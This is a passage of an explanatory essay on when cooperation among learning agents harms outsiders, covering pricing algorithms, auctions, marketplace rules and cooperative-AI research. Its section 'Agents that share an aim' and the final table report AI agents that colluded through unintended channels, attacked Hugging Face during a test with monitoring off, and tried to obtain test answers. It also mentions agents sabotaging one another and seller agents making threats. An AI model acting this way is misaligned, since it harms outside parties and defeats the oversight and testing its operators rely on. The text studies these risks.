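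The last part of the price increase harms buyers most relative to the profit it adds. When the price rises from 1.775 to the monopoly level of 1.925, the firms gain 0.031 and buyers lose 0.118, nearly four times as much. Below 1.775, buyers lose less than one and a half times what the firms gain. Learning agents that stop short of the monopoly price therefore give up very little profit and spare buyers a much larger loss.

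One can draw up the same account for any group of cooperating agents, though seldom this precisely. Three questions help predict the result. Do the players gain by taking from outsiders, or by ending waste between themselves? Can the outsiders respond by leaving, buying elsewhere or changing the rules? Does the activity that the players restrain itself harm anyone?

### Where the players' gain comes from

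In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two players who move from mutual defection to mutual cooperation raise their combined payoff from 2 to 6. They had been wasting the extra 4 by defecting, as agents do when they freeze each other instead of harvesting apples, so the gain does not come from anyone else.

Sellers in a price war may also see cooperation as a benefit, because each would earn more if both stopped cutting prices. But their customers would then pay more. The harm is even clearer when bidders in an auction cooperate by bidding low, because whatever they save is revenue the auctioneer loses.

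Many cases mix the two sources. In the earlier example of two firms that divide two markets between them, the firms together gain 178 on each good and buyers lose 222. But the division also ends some waste, because the high-cost firm had been making about 13 units at an extra cost of 10 each, and moving production to its rival saves 133. Buyers get none of this saving, because the remaining firm raises its price from 63 to 70.

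If the high-cost firm's unit cost is 60 instead of 50, buyers lose 106 on each good when the firms divide the markets, and the firms gain 144. The players and outsiders together are better off by 39, even though the outsiders are worse off.

Economists disagree about how to judge such a case. Under a total-welfare standard, a unit of profit counts as much as a unit saved by a buyer, so the second division is an improvement. Profits also go to people, and a rule that ignored them would forbid large cost savings to spare buyers a small price increase. Under a consumer-welfare standard, both divisions are harmful because buyers lose in both. The firms in the second example could fully compensate their customers and still keep 39, but nothing requires them to do so.

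The measured harm also depends on the standard used. In the two-seller market, a move to the joint-monopoly price reduces total welfare by 14 per cent and consumer surplus by 54 per cent. In the auction, total welfare does not change. Total welfare is a poor guide to whether cooperation harms outsiders, because it offsets their losses against the gains of the players who caused them. It may still be the better guide for someone designing a whole economy.

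Not all outsiders are consumers, either. When sellers on Amazon avoid outbidding each other for advertising, the loser is Amazon.

### Whether outsiders can respond

In the two-seller market, about 6 per cent of buyers buy nothing at the competitive price and 27 per cent at the joint-monopoly price. The risk of losing the remaining buyers stops the firms from charging even more.

A better alternative would protect buyers further. Suppose a shop outside the cooperation offers something worth 0.5 more to buyers than buying nothing, which is about as attractive as either firm's product at the competitive price. Raising the outside option in the demand formula from 0 to 0.5 lowers the competitive price to 1.40 and the joint-monopoly price to 1.59. Moving from the competitive price to the joint-monopoly price then costs buyers 0.13 instead of 0.39. Even buyers who never visit the other shop benefit,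 because the two firms have to price as if they might.

Buyers who can't refuse are at the other extreme, like those in Nisan and Zerah's example of arbitrarily high prices. Real outsiders usually fall in between. A tenant can move, but moving is expensive, and the next building's landlord may use the same software.

Unlike most buyers, an auctioneer can change the rules, for example by telling bidders the minimum bid that would have won. Online marketplaces have similar power over their sellers because they decide which products a shopper sees.

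### A marketplace that rewards price cuts

Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest studied what a marketplace could achieve with that power. Under their simpler rule, shoppers see only the cheapest products in a category. With two sellers, the marketplace displays only the one with the lower price and chooses at random if their prices are equal. The table shows the rule's predicted effects, calculated from the demand and surplus formulas.

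| Sellers' behaviour | Price, both shown | Consumer surplus, both shown | Price, one shown | Consumer surplus, one shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They compete | 1.473 | 0.715 | 1.000 | 1.005 |
| They maximise joint profit | 1.925 | 0.327 | 1.802 | 0.291 |

Competing sellers cut their prices to cost, because whichever seller charges more sells nothing. Shoppers lose some variety, but the low price more than makes up for it. In general, Johnson and colleagues prove that shoppers gain from competing sellers as long as the marketplace displays more than about 37 per cent of the products.

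If the sellers collude fully, the same rule makes shoppers worse off. The cartel lowers its price a little, but not enough to compensate for the missing product. The sellers can take turns being displayed, so each still gets its share of the monopoly profit. A seller that undercuts wins every sale for one period and then faces a price war. With two sellers, the cartel therefore survives whenever the discount factor δ is at least 0.5.

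A more elaborate rule protects the undercutter from that price war. The seller on display keeps its place in the next period as long as it doesn't raise its price and no rival undercuts it by more than a set margin. Suppose this margin is 0.30 and no seller can charge less than its cost of 1. Two colluding sellers that charge 1.802 and take turns each earn an average of 0.276 per period. One of them could undercut slightly, win the display, and then charge 1.30 forever. No rival could undercut 1.30 by more than 0.30, so the seller would keep its place and earn 0.283 per period, which is more than it would earn by colluding, however patient it is. Since both sellers want to be on display, the price should fall to cost.

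Q-learners responded in the predicted direction, though less completely. In these experiments, with δ = 0.95, they charged 1.68 on average without any steering. When the simpler rule applied to all shoppers, prices fell by about 7 per cent and so did consumer surplus, because shoppers had less variety. When products were much closer substitutes, the rule raised consumer surplus by 35 per cent. The rule also helped consumers when the agents were less patient, as expected if impatient agents behave more like competitors.

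The second rule did better. At its best setting, where 96 per cent of shoppers saw one product and the rest saw both, prices fell by 18 per cent and consumer surplus rose by 25 per cent. When the agents could also remember which seller had been on display, consumer surplus rose by 50 per cent. Johnson and colleagues also varied the learning rate and the speed at which exploration declined, with 70 per cent of shoppers seeing a single product. The second rule helped shoppers in 68 per cent of the combinations and the first in 13 per cent. With three sellers, these figures were 98 per cent and zero.

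Much of the benefit disappeared when every shopper saw only one product. A seller that is not displayed then earns nothing over a wide range of prices, so it gets no feedback showing that a lower price would help. In the version published in *Econometrica*, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) conclude that helping consumers may require rules that take account of past prices and favour one seller over another. They argue that such rules work because they make it harder for agents to take turns and split the profit.

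Brero, Lepore and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms*, object that these rules leave consumers with a single seller. *Supplement to "Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms"* (2023) contains a version that displays several, but its guarantee of prices at cost requires a great many competitors. With the demand used here, displaying two products would take nearly 6,000 sellers. (The condition is sufficient and may not be necessary.)

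Brero and colleagues instead let the marketplace learn its own rule for choosing which sellers to display. Their program commits to a rule, waits while simulated Q-learning sellers adjust to it, and only then receives a reward equal to consumer surplus. The reward therefore depends on the prices sellers settle on rather than on their first reaction. The learned rules did better than the handwritten ones and still worked after the sellers' costs changed. They also worked when the program could not see the sellers' private value estimates, which no real marketplace could see.

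Shoppers benefit from these rules only if the marketplace, a more powerful outsider whose interests only partly match theirs, chooses to use them. A marketplace that takes a share of sellers' revenue can lose money when prices fall. For the second rule, with two sellers and the usual demand, Johnson and colleagues calculate that the number of shoppers would have to grow by 2 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in consumer surplus to keep revenue constant. If the sellers' products were closer substitutes, 0.3 per cent would be enough.

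### When restraint protects someone else

A cartel profits by selling less, so if its product harms people who neither make nor buy it, those people benefit from the cartel.

Suppose each unit in the two-seller market causes pollution that costs the firms' neighbours h. The firms sell 0.943 units per period at the competitive price and 0.730 at the joint-monopoly price, so raising the price from one to the other saves the neighbours 0.213 × h. Buyers and firms together lose 0.159. The price increase therefore raises total welfare if h is above about 0.75, which is three-quarters of what a unit costs to make. At 1.775, the price the agents typically learn, the threshold is 0.65.

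Even then, the cartel helps only by accident, because it charges 1.925 whether h is 0.1 or 2, while the price that takes full account of the pollution is 1 + h. If h is below 0.47, the competitive price already limits sales at least as much as needed. The firms might also agree not to spend money on cleaner production, which would raise their profits but leave their neighbours with more pollution.

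A tax would reduce pollution by as much as the cartel does, at a lower cost to buyers. If the two firms compete and pay a tax of 0.53 on each unit, they charge 1.925, and the tax brings in about 0.39 per period, enough to repay buyers everything they lose. The case for a polluting cartel is therefore strongest where no government can or will impose such a tax.

Whether cooperation harms outsiders can depend on the period considered. If two fishing fleets agree to catch less, people who buy fish this year pay more. But if the stock would otherwise collapse, the agreement benefits both the fleets and people who want to buy fish in ten years. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* accordingly counts the depletion of a shared natural resource as a failure to cooperate, although an authority that looked only at this year's prices might see the fleets' agreement as a cartel.

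### Rivals who gain from a cartel they never joined

Sellers outside a cartel can also gain from it. In the four-firm market that Lee used for language models, each firm charges 1.33 and earns 0.081 per period under competition. If three of the firms maximise their joint profit while the fourth maximises its own, the demand formula implies that the three charge 1.59 and the fourth charges 1.41. Each cartel member then earns 0.112. The fourth firm earns 0.159, almost twice what it earned under competition, because many customers who leave the other three come to it. Buyers lose 0.193.

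Lee cites a 1983 model by d'Aspremont and colleagues with the same logic. In that model, sellers outside a cartel do better than its members because they don't have to restrict their output. The DeepSeek sellers that earned more than the price-leading Gemini sellers were in a similar position, though the Gemini sellers had no cartel agreement.

Sheltered rivals make it harder to detect harm by looking at who profits or who complains. The fourth firm gains the most, yet it has only responded to the prices it faced. It also knows more about the market than any customer does, but has no reason to report what it sees. Buyers may still benefit in the longer run if the high price leads this firm to expand or attracts new firms.

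A cartel shelters a rival this way only if it holds back from competing with that rival as well as among its own members. A group of sellers can also cooperate against a rival, for example by refusing to supply it or by threatening a price war, as some of the vending-machine agents did. The rival then loses, and its customers either lose too or briefly pay lower prices.

### High prices with and without punishment

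Calvano and colleagues use "collusion" only for prices sustained by a reward-punishment scheme, while Dou and colleagues also apply it to a shared bias. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso observe that the narrower definition made the 2020 experiment matter to regulators, because high prices alone could be an artefact of the learning method, whereas retaliation suggests a cartel. They found no reward-punishment scheme in their own agents, yet they still call the outcome collusion in their paper's title.

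High prices that sellers sustain without punishing each other may not count as collusion. They still harm buyers as much as the same prices sustained by punishment, because consumer surplus in the two-seller market depends only on the two prices.

The narrower view is more useful for assigning blame, since a shopkeeper who never discovers that a lower price would be more profitable has threatened nobody. It also helps predict what will bring prices down. Better information about demand can correct a shared mistake, but it won't change the behavior of sellers who already know that undercutting would raise their profits for a day and then reduce them for a month.

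### How research on cooperative AI treats outsiders

Researchers in cooperative AI mostly study how to help agents cooperate when they would otherwise fail to. Dafoe and colleagues listed harm to outsiders among the possible downsides of cooperation in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, and five years later Hammond and colleagues made collusion a main category in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. The later paper classifies failures first by whether we want the agents to cooperate or compete, and then by whether their objectives are identical, partly shared or opposed. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate between agents that want the same thing. Conflict is a failure to cooperate between agents whose interests only partly overlap, and collusion is cooperation where we wanted competition.

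Outsiders can suffer from all three. To illustrate miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on American driving conventions, where cars move right to let an emergency vehicle through, and another on Indian conventions, where they move left. Paired in simulated traffic, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 trials, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. On a real road, this failure would harm the people waiting for the ambulance, so more cooperation between the agents would help outsiders too.

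Whether an outcome is a conflict depends on which parties are counted. Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome off the Pareto frontier, meaning that some other outcome would make at least one party better off and none worse off. If only the two sellers count, ordinary price competition is a conflict, since both would earn more at a price of 1.925, and a cartel resolves it. If buyers also count, competition is no longer a conflict, but the cartel is. Buyers could pay the firms 0.30 per period to return to the competitive price, which would leave the firms better off by 0.07 and the buyers by 0.09.

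Hammond and colleagues assume from the start that agents should compete in markets, so they don't count that competition as conflict. This is sensible, but it assumes we already know what outsiders need. For the fishing fleets or the polluting cartel, someone first has to work out who is affected and how. Hammond and colleagues also expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems improve, but warn that conflict and collusion could get worse, because in those cases the agents' own objectives lead them away from the outcome people want.

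### Agents that share an aim

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face while taking a cybersecurity test. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, August 2026) describes how agents that were supposed to work independently coordinated through channels not intended for that purpose. Some reasoned that they should carry on because their peers were doing so. According to Anderson, the agents were mainly trying to get the answers to the test.

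Hugging Face was an outsider. It was neither one of the agents nor the party they worked for, and it could respond only once the attack was under way. But the agents' cooperation differed from that of rival sellers. A seller gains by undercutting its partner, so sellers' cooperation has to be sustained by punishment, error or habit. The agents in the test had similar aims, and one agent's success took nothing from another, so they had no temptation to defect and didn't need threats to keep them cooperating.

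It also differed in what the agents did together. Sellers, bidders and traders cooperate by holding back, so the effect on outsiders depends on whether the activity they restrain was harmful or useful. These agents helped each other do more than they could have done alone, and the activity itself was harmful.

Anderson cautions that the agents that found one another had probably already been looking for ways to cheat, so joining the group may have encouraged them more than it changed them. OpenAI had also turned off its monitoring for these tests, and outside investigations were still going on when he wrote. OpenAI believes that training its agents to assist a coordinating agent had made them more inclined to defer to others. If so, training meant to help agents work together also made them easier to recruit into the group.

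Training agents to hold firmly to their own tasks makes them harder to recruit into an attack, but it may also lead them to fight each other. Anderson points to an experiment in which Anthropic gave agents slightly different goals for the same body of code, and they began to sabotage one another. A truce between those agents would have ended the waste without harming outsiders. Anderson doubts that anyone yet knows how to train agents to make that truce and also refuse to join an attack.

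### The cases compared

The table shows who gains and who loses in each case. Where a case has several results, the last column gives one that shows the scale of the harm.

| Case | What holds the cooperation up | Where the players' gain comes from | Outsiders | Effect on outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Trigger strategies, influence on the other's learning, or habits formed in training | Ending mutual defection | None in the game | None |
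| Q-learning sellers | A stable pattern specific to the pair; researchers dispute the role of punishment | Buyers | Buyers | Lose 0.27 per period at a price of 1.775, while the sellers gain 0.20 |
| Sellers that cannot punish | Errors about undercutting, or one seller's commitment to random prices | Buyers | Buyers | Pay 0.74 instead of almost nothing when one seller commits |
| Q-learning bidders, first-price auction | Estimates that keep returning to low bids | The auctioneer | The auctioneer | Receives 0.24 instead of at least 0.90 |
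| Informed traders | Punishment when prices reveal deviations; a shared bias when they don't | Other investors | Other investors, and anyone who relies on the price | Investors who ignore news lose 125 instead of 111 under full collusion; prices are less informative |
| Language-model sellers without messages | High opening prices and reluctance to cut them; possibly fear of a price war | Buyers | Buyers | Lose about 0.20 per period at GPT-4's average price of 1.69 |
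| Language-model sellers with messages | Open agreements, threats and conditional supply | Buyers | Buyers, and sometimes a rival that depends on the others for stock | Unmeasured; some agreements collapsed at once |
| Petrol stations | Fast responses to price cuts | Drivers | Drivers | Station margins almost 40 per cent higher where all adopt |
| Sellers on Amazon | Programs that regularly reset prices upwards | Shoppers | Shoppers | Lower prices at first, then higher ones |
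| Landlords with shared software | Recommendations from a common vendor | Tenants | Tenants | Pay an estimated $25 a month more; landlords and RealPage deny wrongdoing |
| A polluting cartel (hypothetical) | Any of the above | Buyers | Buyers and neighbours | Buyers lose and neighbours gain |
| Three colluding firms and a fourth (hypothetical) | Any of the above | Buyers | Buyers and the fourth firm | Buyers lose 0.19 and the fourth firm gains 0.08 |
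| The attack on Hugging Face | Similar aims, imitation and unintended communication | Access to another company's systems | Hugging Face | A real attack on a company with no part in the test |
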